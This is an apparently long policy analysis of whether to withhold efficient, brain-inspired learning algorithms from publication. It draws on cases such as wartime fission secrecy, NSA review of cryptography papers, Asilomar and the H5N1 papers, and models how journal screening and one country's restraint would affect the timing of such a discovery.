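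Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski refused. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they feared losing funding for nuclear power if competitors published first. As far as they could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced the same finding as theirs.

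Nearly everyone else had accepted the plan, but one refusal defeated it, and the Columbia group then gave up and published too. In April the French estimated that each fission releases three to four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Their paper led George Thomson to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office.

#### What changed in 1940

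The war made it easier to keep results secret. Szilard held back one of his papers in February 1940, and that spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to keep the result secret. German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians attribute the German choice of heavy water more to the cost of making pure graphite.

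In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's account of the first step in that process. They hadn't connected their work with fission. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor might produce material for a bomb. Neuroscientists could easily make the same mistake as McMillan and Abelson, because a finding about sleep or synapses may look like ordinary biology to the person who made it.

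The many protests against the paper by McMillan and Abelson helped to settle the matter. Gregory Breit, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the others privately. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear in print with its original date. Within weeks he had stopped the open publication of sensitive fission research in America. The government took no part. In April an admiral had told the physicists to organise any censorship themselves. After the war, the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

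Outsiders could infer from the missing papers that secret research was under way. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's profile, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and urged Stalin to restart Soviet research. He also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, according to the Nuclear Museum. The censorship itself was not secret, since TIME reported it and noted that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. Soviet spies confirmed Flerov's suspicion and would presumably have alerted Stalin without him.

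If the best-known researchers on cortical learning all stopped publishing in the same year, AI companies would draw a similar conclusion. Withholding an occasional result would attract less attention.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Cryptographers produce algorithms, so their experience is closer to the present problem. In the late 1970s, American academics published several major advances, including methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign governments would adopt them.

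According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially told a professional society of engineers that a planned talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export laws. On the advice of the university's lawyers, Hellman gave his students' talks himself, because the students would have been more vulnerable in a legal dispute.

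In 1980 the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to take over the funding of research proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes two letters that Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, sent to the National Science Foundation that summer. He wrote that the research would probably harm national security if published openly, and suggested that Adleman and Rivest contact the NSA about support instead. The story reached the front page of the New York Times.

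The two sides then negotiated. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at about the time they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly, request any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but would not have to comply. One member of the study group, George Davida, dissented. The government had briefly placed his own patent application under a secrecy order in 1978. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* confirms that the NSA got its agreement to review articles before publication.

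The arrangement faded over the following decade. Authors had no incentive to take part, and the NSA often couldn't explain an objection without revealing what it knew. Foreign cryptographers had never agreed to the arrangement, and banks and software companies wanted strong codes. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to it, but a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. By the 1990s the main dispute was over exports of encryption software.

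The NSA's one qualification as a reviewer was that its own secret research helped it recognise dangerous papers. No public body knows more than academics about efficient learning. The leading AI companies might, but they would have a commercial reason to want to read the manuscripts.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known early case of restraint in AI. In February 2019 the company described the model but held back the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages, ending with the largest that November. By then two master's students at Brown University had built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. They could start from OpenAI's paper because the company had published the method while withholding the trained weights.

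Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some critics borrowed their arguments from software security, where a month is often long enough to fix a flaw. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous, and later argued that the danger was a reason to publish them. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, and the episode shows little about how long a method would stay secret if nobody described it.

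Companies now hold back the methods too. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of its training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on a Stanford index of AI developers' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, has published fairly detailed accounts of how it trains its models.

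Competition seems to explain most of this secrecy. A company that hid a training method mainly because it was dangerous would hesitate to use it in its own products, or would at least tell a regulator. Commercial secrecy slows competitors while the company that found the method uses it immediately. The secrets also leak, partly because California courts won't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

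A university scientist who withholds a learning rule and doesn't use it would delay both its first use and its spread. Few people in AI companies are free to do that, because their employers pay them to improve the products.

### Agreements across a whole field

Biologists have agreed on restraint at least twice. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a scale of precautions, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, but kept a few experiments off limits. The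 NIH turned the scale into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

The feared accidents never happened, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and most scientists could then do their planned experiments with some extra care. In 1974 nearly everyone who could do the work was at a university or public institute, and Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach once companies dominated a field.

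The other case concerns mirror-image bacteria. Most of life's molecules come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape human immune systems, as well as the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for the work. Several of them had been interested in creating mirror life, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards it and stopped.

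The mirror-life group had a clear target, because a cell either consists of mirror-image molecules or doesn't. Few laboratories could attempt to make such a cell, and the scientists thought success was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a nearly finished project. The group also left scientists free to make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The lack of an obvious buyer for mirror bacteria may be the group's biggest advantage.

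An agreement on efficient learning would lack most of these advantages. Researchers can describe the forbidden result in advance only by what it would do. Thousands of people in companies and universities could find it, and whoever did could become very rich. Researchers would also have to give up the useful product, whereas biologists after Asilomar kept recombinant DNA and made insulin with it.

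The small group of neuroscientists who study how the cortex learns might still agree to a narrower promise. Anyone who found a biological rule that clearly needed less data and less computation than backpropagation would show it to a few safety researchers before publishing it. The promise would rarely, if ever, apply, so it would be a small burden. Based on Breit's arrangement, they could add a dated record of the discovery to protect a young scientist's claim to it. Szilard went further and proposed paying junior physicists for papers they withheld.

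### What brain researchers have said

Byrnes is the clearest example of someone who says as little as he can about how the cortex learns. The field's official statements deal with other dangers. In 2018 the Human Brain Project's ethics group published an opinion on dual use that examined political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research. The opinion focuses on what states might do with neurotechnology and brain-inspired machines, and does not propose withholding efficient learning algorithms.

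The NIH BRAIN Initiative's summary of its 2024 workshop calls for "proactive ethical frameworks" to protect privacy, agency and identity. These concerns are sensible for people with brain implants but unrelated to how cheaply someone could train an AI. Speakers treated the brain's efficiency as something to copy. A funding panel that included the Department of Defense covered topics such as cybersecurity and machines that keep learning in extreme conditions.

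Zador and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that researchers should establish norms now, while the community is small and the technology is new. This is also the best argument for an early agreement on learning rules, but they don't discuss withholding anything. The dangers they list are robots that hurt people, machines that manipulate emotions and systems that are hard to certify because they never stop learning. They want AI that learns from less data and eventually a supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt. They object that the cost of AI now concentrates it in a few companies, so they see making it cheaper as part of the solution.

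None of the three statements addresses the possibility that an efficient learning rule might weaken limits on chips. Their authors may have considered the idea too speculative, or they may disagree with it. Anyone who wants a norm would first have to persuade them that the problem exists.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

AI companies' staff have gone further than neuroscientists. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later total of 1,324. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

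Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter whose signatories say that society may need to buy time, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Joliot's group might have taken Szilard's plan more seriously if people of similar standing had endorsed it. By one count, about 4% of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees signed the letter.

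The statement doesn't specify when governments should use the tools or what the tools would be. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it also doesn't state plainly that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz shares some of that regret but thinks the vagueness persuaded more people to sign. Geoff Penington, who signed it and works at OpenAI, said a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. He added that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

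The signatories also do not address publication, neuroscience or developers too small to count as frontier companies. Tools for pacing a few companies with enormous data centres would do little to slow a start-up that had discovered how to manage with sixty chips. Signing does not commit anyone to report such a discovery to a government or keep it out of their next product, even though many of the people most likely to make one through machine learning work at the companies whose staff signed.

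## Review of sensitive papers by journals and conferences

A scientist who finds an efficient learning rule and doesn't keep it secret will probably send it to a journal or a conference. A few outside reviewers then read the paper before it is officially published and can ask for changes or reject it. Biology journals have used this stage since 2003 to look for papers that might help terrorists. The big machine learning conferences have held ethics reviews since the early 2020s.

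### From submission to decision

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that asks, among other things, what harm their work could do. Technical reviewers can flag a paper, and an ethics reviewer then assesses its risks and suggests changes. NeurIPS (2026) describes the ethics review as advice. The main programme committee decides what to accept, and it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

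The 16 journals of the American Society for Microbiology screen every manuscript for biosecurity concerns rather than relying on a reviewer to raise them (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023, *Biorisk Management Case Study*). Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of pathogens on a US government list, and people also check it against a set of questions. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee of biosecurity specialists.

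An editor can publish a sensitive paper as it is, publish it with an editorial about the risks, ask the authors to remove details, or reject it. In theory, the editor could also publish the conclusions and give the methods only to approved readers.

During review, editors, reviewers and outside advisers read the manuscript. At AI conferences, some of them work for AI companies, because those companies employ so many of the experts. They promise confidentiality, but they can't choose to forget a good idea, so the first people outside the team to read about an efficient learning rule might be its competitors.

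Authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, Campbell (2005) explained that *Nature*, which he edited, kept rejections confidential by default, even if the reason was security. Editors could choose to alert an agency, but no system existed for warning other journals.

### The 2003 statement in practice

After somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, biologists feared that Congress would regulate what they published. In January 2003 about thirty editors, scientists and officials met in Washington, with the FBI and CIA represented. According to Campbell, the security officials wanted scientists to deal with the problem themselves and were not asking for tighter restrictions at that point.

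In its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), the Journal Editors and Authors Group agreed that an editor who thinks a paper would do more harm than good should have it changed or not publish it. But the group conceded that nobody could yet capture the dangerous information "with lists or definitions". The microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained about this in *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003).

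Campbell reported these results two and a half years later:

| Journals | Manuscripts that got extra attention | Manuscripts refused |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | More than 500 | None |
| *PNAS* | More than 100 mentioned the most dangerous pathogens or toxins | None, but one delayed |
| *Nature* journals | Several | None |
| *Science* | Not given | None, though he had still to check |

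*PNAS* delayed a paper that modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The US health department said it had advised the author against publishing, but he said he had never received a reply. The journal talked to officials and then published the paper.

As of 2023, the American Society for Microbiology's journals had still never rejected or redacted a paper over concerns about misuse. Nightingale's *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. It also describes an editor who refused two papers on those grounds. One of them explained how to mix smallpox virus with powders that would defeat the usual tests, and it was published elsewhere.

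Many journals do not check whether submitted research could be misused. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues, which 155 life-science journals answered. Only 7.7% had a written policy on such "dual-use" research, and 5.8% had reviewed a paper of this kind in the previous five years. One editor thought a "dual-use policy" meant using two methods of peer review.

These figures may mean that dangerous papers are rare, that authors remove the worst details before submitting, or that editors are reluctant to refuse good science. Whatever the reason, microbiology editors have lists of dangerous pathogens to search for and have still almost never stopped a paper, so editors without such a list would probably stop even fewer.

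### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it spreads poorly between people. The NIH paid two teams to find out whether it could evolve to spread better. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam mutated a wild H5N1 virus and then let it evolve in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, until it passed between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, in Wisconsin and Tokyo, mutated one H5N1 gene and put it into a milder flu virus, which also spread between ferrets.

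Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) began receiving both manuscripts by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

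On 21 November, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a member, disliked redaction at first but decided the work was too easy to repeat, and he didn't want to "put a recipe out there". The US government adopted the advice in December. The advice was not binding, but both journals delayed publishing the papers.

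On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They agreed to extend it when the 60 days ended, according to Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored*. They resumed the experiments in January 2013, nearly two years before the US government paused funding for such work.

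In February, the World Health Organization held a meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, that recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that the mutant viruses weren't necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some readers of the manuscripts had not understood. The NIH then asked the NSABB to reconsider.

The board met on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that Fouchier's data would not let anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to make a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that the mutations did seem to make such a virus.

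Some members also objected to the process. Michael Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided. The NIH had paid for the experiments, managed the board and funded some of its members. One of those members, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the thought of voting against his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, which published it on 22 June. According to the blog emptywheel (2012), *Science* devoted the whole issue to the virus and let anyone read it without a subscription. The board's first advice delayed Kawaoka's paper by at most about five months and Fouchier's by at most about seven.

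### What redaction could not do

The board wanted to share the details only with people who needed them, but no system for this existed. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told its members that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out setting one up quickly. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 US policy has allowed only open publication or classification of basic research. Classification was impractical because the work had been done in ordinary laboratories, so the board had to choose between full publication and none.

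Redaction would also have offended countries that supplied virus samples. Indonesian farmers had lost their flocks to H5N1, and the country's officials could have seen redaction as Americans withholding information about an Indonesian disease.

Redaction also could not hide that the experiment had worked. Fouchier had already announced the result to an audience in Malta, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. A capable virologist who learned that a few mutations were enough would know what to try.

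A learning algorithm would be even harder to redact. Flu researchers can leave out the mutations and still warn health officials that the virus could become airborne. A paper on a learning algorithm could report high scores and leave out the algorithm itself, but then nobody could check the claim, and every competitor would know that such an algorithm exists.

Redaction has worked at least once. *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) describes a team that reported a new botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. At the team's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its requirement to publish the genetic sequence. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did work. The team wanted to withhold only one detail, which the rest of the paper didn't need, and everyone knew that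 the secrecy could end once there was an antitoxin. No comparable event would make it safe to publish a withheld learning rule, so an editor would have to choose an arbitrary release date.

### Current rules in machine learning and neuroscience

In 2026 NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July. The committee does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight kinds of risk, including privacy, discrimination, environmental impact, and safety and security.

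NeurIPS's latest published counts seem to be from 2023. Reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.8%) that year, down from 4.4% in 2022 (NeurIPS, 2023). The most common concern in the main track was discrimination and bias. At the 2023 rate, the 21,575 submissions in 2025 would have produced about 800 flags. ICML, the other very large general conference, doesn't seem to publish counts.

Many ethics flags are unfounded. NeurIPS (2022) reports that reviewers flagged 81 papers about datasets and benchmarks that year, and ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers wrongly flag a substantial number of language-processing papers merely because a section is missing.

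None of these rules mentions the hazard that concerns supporters of delay, which is a harmless-looking paper that makes learning much more efficient. Two come close to exempting such a paper. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors need not fully address risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in speculative ways. Under NeurIPS's checklist, they need not point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help someone make deepfakes faster. These exemptions are sensible, because without them nearly every paper on training methods would carry the same warning.

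A determined reviewer could object to a paper describing an efficient learning rule by citing a broad clause in NeurIPS's code of ethics, which asks authors to consider foreseeable misuse that could injure or kill people. But the code also requires enough information for others to reproduce the results, so authors who withheld the learning rule would violate it.

Journals' rules are no better suited to the problem. Springer, which publishes *Machine Learning*, has a policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern* that lets editors decline work that could be directly misapplied to threaten public health, safety or security. An efficient learning rule poses no direct threat, because the harm would come from a system later trained with it. The *Nature* journals, which include *Nature Neuroscience*, designed their adviser network to address the risk of biological weapons. At *Transactions on Machine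 Learning Research*, a reviewer with ethical concerns can ask for a statement of broader impact, but this leaves the rest of the paper unchanged.

### Three dangerous papers in 30,000

Suppose that a conference receives 30,000 submissions, that three of them describe a dangerously efficient learning rule, and that a screen catches 80% of dangerous papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flagged papers that are really dangerous is

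ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all submissions that are dangerous (0.0001), s is the chance of catching one (0.8) and f is the rate of false alarms (0.01). The screen flags about 300 harmless papers and 2.4 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Reviewing about 300 flagged papers would be manageable. If three experts spent three hours on each, they would need about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. NeurIPS handled 502 flagged papers in 2023. Authors would bear more of the burden than reviewers. If each paper waited three months, the delays to harmless research would total 75 years, and much of that would fall on doctoral students who need publications to get a job.

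The screen would also have to catch every dangerous paper, because one is enough to release the algorithm. If there are three such papers and the screen has an 80% chance of catching each, it catches all three only 51% of the time.

Both accuracy figures are generous. Reviewers often disagree even about which papers are good. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If a screen caught only 20% of dangerous papers, it would find all three less than 1% of the time.

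### Papers that reviewers would miss or see too late

AI researchers usually post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before reviewers have finished or even started. NeurIPS (2026) provides a preprint option in its template. If a team posted its paper in May, it would have been public for two months before the ethics review began in July.

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) examined how three large preprint servers screen submissions. Staff at bioRxiv and medRxiv look for dangerous biology. arXiv, where AI researchers post most of their papers, has moderators, but its description of their work didn't mention security or misuse. At least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one server flags a paper, the others should refuse it until experts have reviewed it. That might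 work because there are few major servers, but researchers could still post a short algorithm on their own website.

A breakthrough may also look unimportant when it is submitted. NeurIPS (2026) now has a category for early ideas, and gives capsule networks as an example. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" presented this new kind of network in 2017 with promising results on handwritten digits, and did not try to show everything it could do. Capsule networks have had little practical influence since. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer at the same conference that year and was mostly about translation. It claimed that the transformer took much less computation to train than its rivals, so a screen for low training computation might have caught it, along with a great many papers that had little influence. Reviewers at a neuroscience journal could likewise overlook the importance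 of a result about synapses, as could the researchers who found it.

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* say that real-world effects often come from many papers combined. If an efficient algorithm were developed over twenty papers, each improving slightly on the last, reviewers could reasonably approve every one.

Companies don't have to submit their work to journals or conferences. Many keep their methods secret, and those that publish can do so before peer review. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, including the trained weights and a description of the method. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September. Review may have improved the paper, but by then the model had been available to download for eight months.

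### The best case for review

Review is most effective with university scientists, who do much of the neuroscience and need publications for their careers. A few changes could make it more effective without relying on editors to recognise danger by instinct.

Authors could report how much data and computation their method needs to match a standard one. If they claimed a tenfold saving in both, on several unrelated kinds of task, the venue could ask an independent laboratory to check. The check should need little data and computation if the claimed saving is real. Most of these claims would probably fail. When ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, the claims for its brain-like design partly failed. The check would remove most of the false alarms and give honest readers independent evidence of whether the method works, which they want anyway.

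A venue could then delay the code's public release. Smith and Sandbrink favour access-controlled repositories, which let reviewers run the code and authors get credit for it before it is public. The delay would do little to protect a learning rule that others could rebuild from the paper, but it might gain weeks or months if the algorithm depended on dozens of fiddly choices that the paper didn't fully describe.

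Warning governments early looks more valuable. *Nature* and *Science* already send papers to journalists under embargo several days before publication. An editor could send a confirmed result to a government AI institute a month or two ahead, without asking the institute to approve publication. Officials could use the time to draft new compute thresholds, ask chip sellers to report smaller orders, and let safety researchers study the algorithm. They would need to name a contact in advance, or the warning might not reach the right people, as apparently happened with the milk paper.

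Warning a government about a submitted algorithm would also create a risk, since that government might use the algorithm itself or keep it from others. Campbell noted in 2005 that editors and scientists outside the United States were wary of American control over publication. AI conferences have authors from dozens of countries, and many would object if the organisers sent their unpublished work to the US government.

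Journal editors would rather not be the last check on risky research. Nightingale reports that editors at a 2008 meeting wanted such research checked from its funding onwards, and the NSABB said much the same after the bird flu dispute. One way to check research earlier is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan of an experiment before anyone carries it out. This suits a team that plans to test whether a particular synaptic rule trains a network efficiently, but it suits exploratory work much less, and someone may find the algorithm while looking for something else.

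## What one country's restraint achieves when others continue

Any rule that American funders or journals adopt mainly binds people in the United States. Scientists elsewhere can carry on, and some will take up the work that Americans drop. How much the rule delays the discovery of an efficient learning algorithm depends on how much of the world's research stops and how much of the stopped research others replace.

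### A model of delay

Suppose that the world, at its present pace, would find an efficient learning algorithm in T years. A group that does a share s of the relevant work stops, and everyone else makes up a fraction c of what the group would have done. The world then loses s(1 − c) of its effort, and the discovery takes

T / (1 − s(1 − c)) years.

With T = 10, s = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the world works at 85% of its former pace and finds the algorithm in about 11.8 years, a delay of 1.8 years. The formula also holds if discovery happens by chance, as in the earlier two-route model, with T as the average wait. The table gives the delay in years for other values when T is 10.

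| Share of work that stops (s) | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

As c, the share of the lost work that others replace, approaches 1, the size of the restrained group hardly matters. If a country that did half of the world's work stopped and others replaced 90% of what it had been doing, the discovery would be delayed by only about six months. If c is above 1, restraint brings the discovery forward. That could happen if scientists who lost their grants moved to better-equipped companies, or if a rival government took the restraint as a sign that the field was important and spent heavily on it.

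The formula assumes that the restraint lasts until somebody finds the algorithm. If it ends after R years, the delay is R × s(1 − c), so five years of restraint by the group in the first example would delay the discovery by nine months. The formula also treats every hour of research as equally useful, although one unusual laboratory might matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. It has no term for what the groups learn from each other, which may matter more than either s or c.

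### How much stops and how much others replace

Nobody seems to have published a count of NeuroAI papers by country, so any figure for the American share is a guess. Americans contributed to about a third of the papers in the three biomedical fields compared in a study of the stem cell restrictions. Most of the 32 people who wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond* with Zador work at American institutions and none works in China, but the paper came out of an American government workshop. A share of a third to a half seems reasonable for the United States as a whole.

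A policy that bound only public funders and philanthropies would affect much less than that. By the earlier rough estimate, they supply about half of the identifiable money for brain-inspired work, which puts s near 0.2. If the total also includes what the large AI companies spend on making models learn from less data, s might be 0.05.

The stem cell case gives a rough value for c. Americans did about a third of the work in the field, and the world lost about one year of work over seven and a half years of restriction, which implies that c averaged about 0.6. It was lower at first and close to 1 by the end. For writing algorithms, as opposed to experimenting on animals, c is probably higher from the start, because companies already have the money and the computers.

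Scientists also move between countries. Pu Muming helped measure the timing rule for synapses in California in the 1990s and now runs a large brain research centre in Shanghai. Zhu Songchun led a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before taking charge of a new institute in Beijing in 2020. Some people refuse to go. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in 2018 a Chinese investor offered $30 million for a fifth of Z Advanced Computing, an American firm with a brain-inspired method of recognising images. The firm would have had to move its headquarters to China. Its founders, who had fled Iran, turned the offer down, partly because they feared the Chinese military would use their work. These anecdotes show that people can move, but they don't show how many would.

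With s at 0.2 and c at 0.6, American funders would delay a discovery ten years away by about ten months. With s at 0.05 and c at 0.8, they would delay it by about five weeks.

### Brain-inspired AI in China

If another country slowed its research, China would be the most likely to do the work instead. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI by modelling human cognition. China's interest predates the current excitement about AI. A 2006 national research plan included brain science among its priorities, and Hannas and Chang note that in 2016 the government made "brain science and brain-inspired research" a major project but left AI off the same list.

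That project became the China Brain Project, which began awarding large grants in 2021, with a reported budget of about 5 billion yuan (roughly $750 million) for its first five years. Its planners call the design "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired computing. An American funder who tried to separate medical neuroscience from research on learning algorithms would be splitting fields that China deliberately combined.

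Hannas and Chang work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), their team collected 850 papers that scientists affiliated with Chinese institutions published between 2018 and 2022 on abilities that general AI would need, such as reasoning, memory and learning from a few examples. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation contributed to 152 of them, and researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) to 39. The team chose the papers by expert judgement and left out thousands on routine applications such as self-driving cars, so the collection shows that the research exists but can't be used to estimate China's share of the world's total.

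Some leading Chinese scientists openly want the efficient, brain-inspired learning algorithm that supporters of delay fear. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Xu Bo, director of the Institute of Automation, and Pu, who argue that backpropagation is resource-intensive and "could be improved or even replaced" by learning rules closer to biology. Their candidates include the timing rule that Pu helped to measure. In May 2023 Beijing's city government promised to support research on how neurons connect and encode information, to inspire new ways of training artificial networks.

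Zhu, who directs BIGAI, draws more on cognitive science than on neuroscience. He thinks enlarging today's language models will never produce general intelligence, and compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. His group works on AI that learns from few examples and sets its own tasks according to built-in values.

The best-known products of the brain-inspired approach are spiking networks. An artificial neuron in an ordinary network passes on a number at every step. In a spiking network, it accumulates input and sends a signal only when it reaches a threshold. Many neurons are therefore inactive at any moment, and the network can use less power on suitable chips. In September 2025, a team at the Institute of Automation that included Guoqi Li and Xu released SpikingBrain, a pair of spiking language models. The team reported matching ordinary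 open models with about 2% of the usual training data. But it built the smaller model from the trained weights of Qwen, a conventional language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had already been trained on the other 98%. SpikingBrain may be an advance in reducing the resources needed to run models, particularly on long documents, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found a learning rule as efficient as the brain's.

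The CSET analysts may also make China's programme look more focused on the brain than it is. Their 2025 report lists 24 papers as examples of Chinese work on the weaknesses of language models. Only three have "brain-inspired" in the title, and many of the others describe ordinary ways to improve language models. Hannas told The Washington Times that 30% to 40% of the Chinese government's spending on general AI may go to alternative approaches. He based this on the number of items in funding documents because outsiders don't know the amounts.

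Observers also disagree about whether China's government is aiming at general AI. A 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis argues that frontier research is a policy goal in its own right, alongside wide use of existing AI. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that official strategies don't explicitly mention artificial general intelligence and that China focuses mainly on applications. Part of the dispute comes from translation, because the same Chinese phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". For the delay model, Chinese scientists' papers matter more than the phrase. At least one large state institute is working on brain-based learning rules and would probably continue if Americans stopped.

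### Whether chip controls push China towards efficiency

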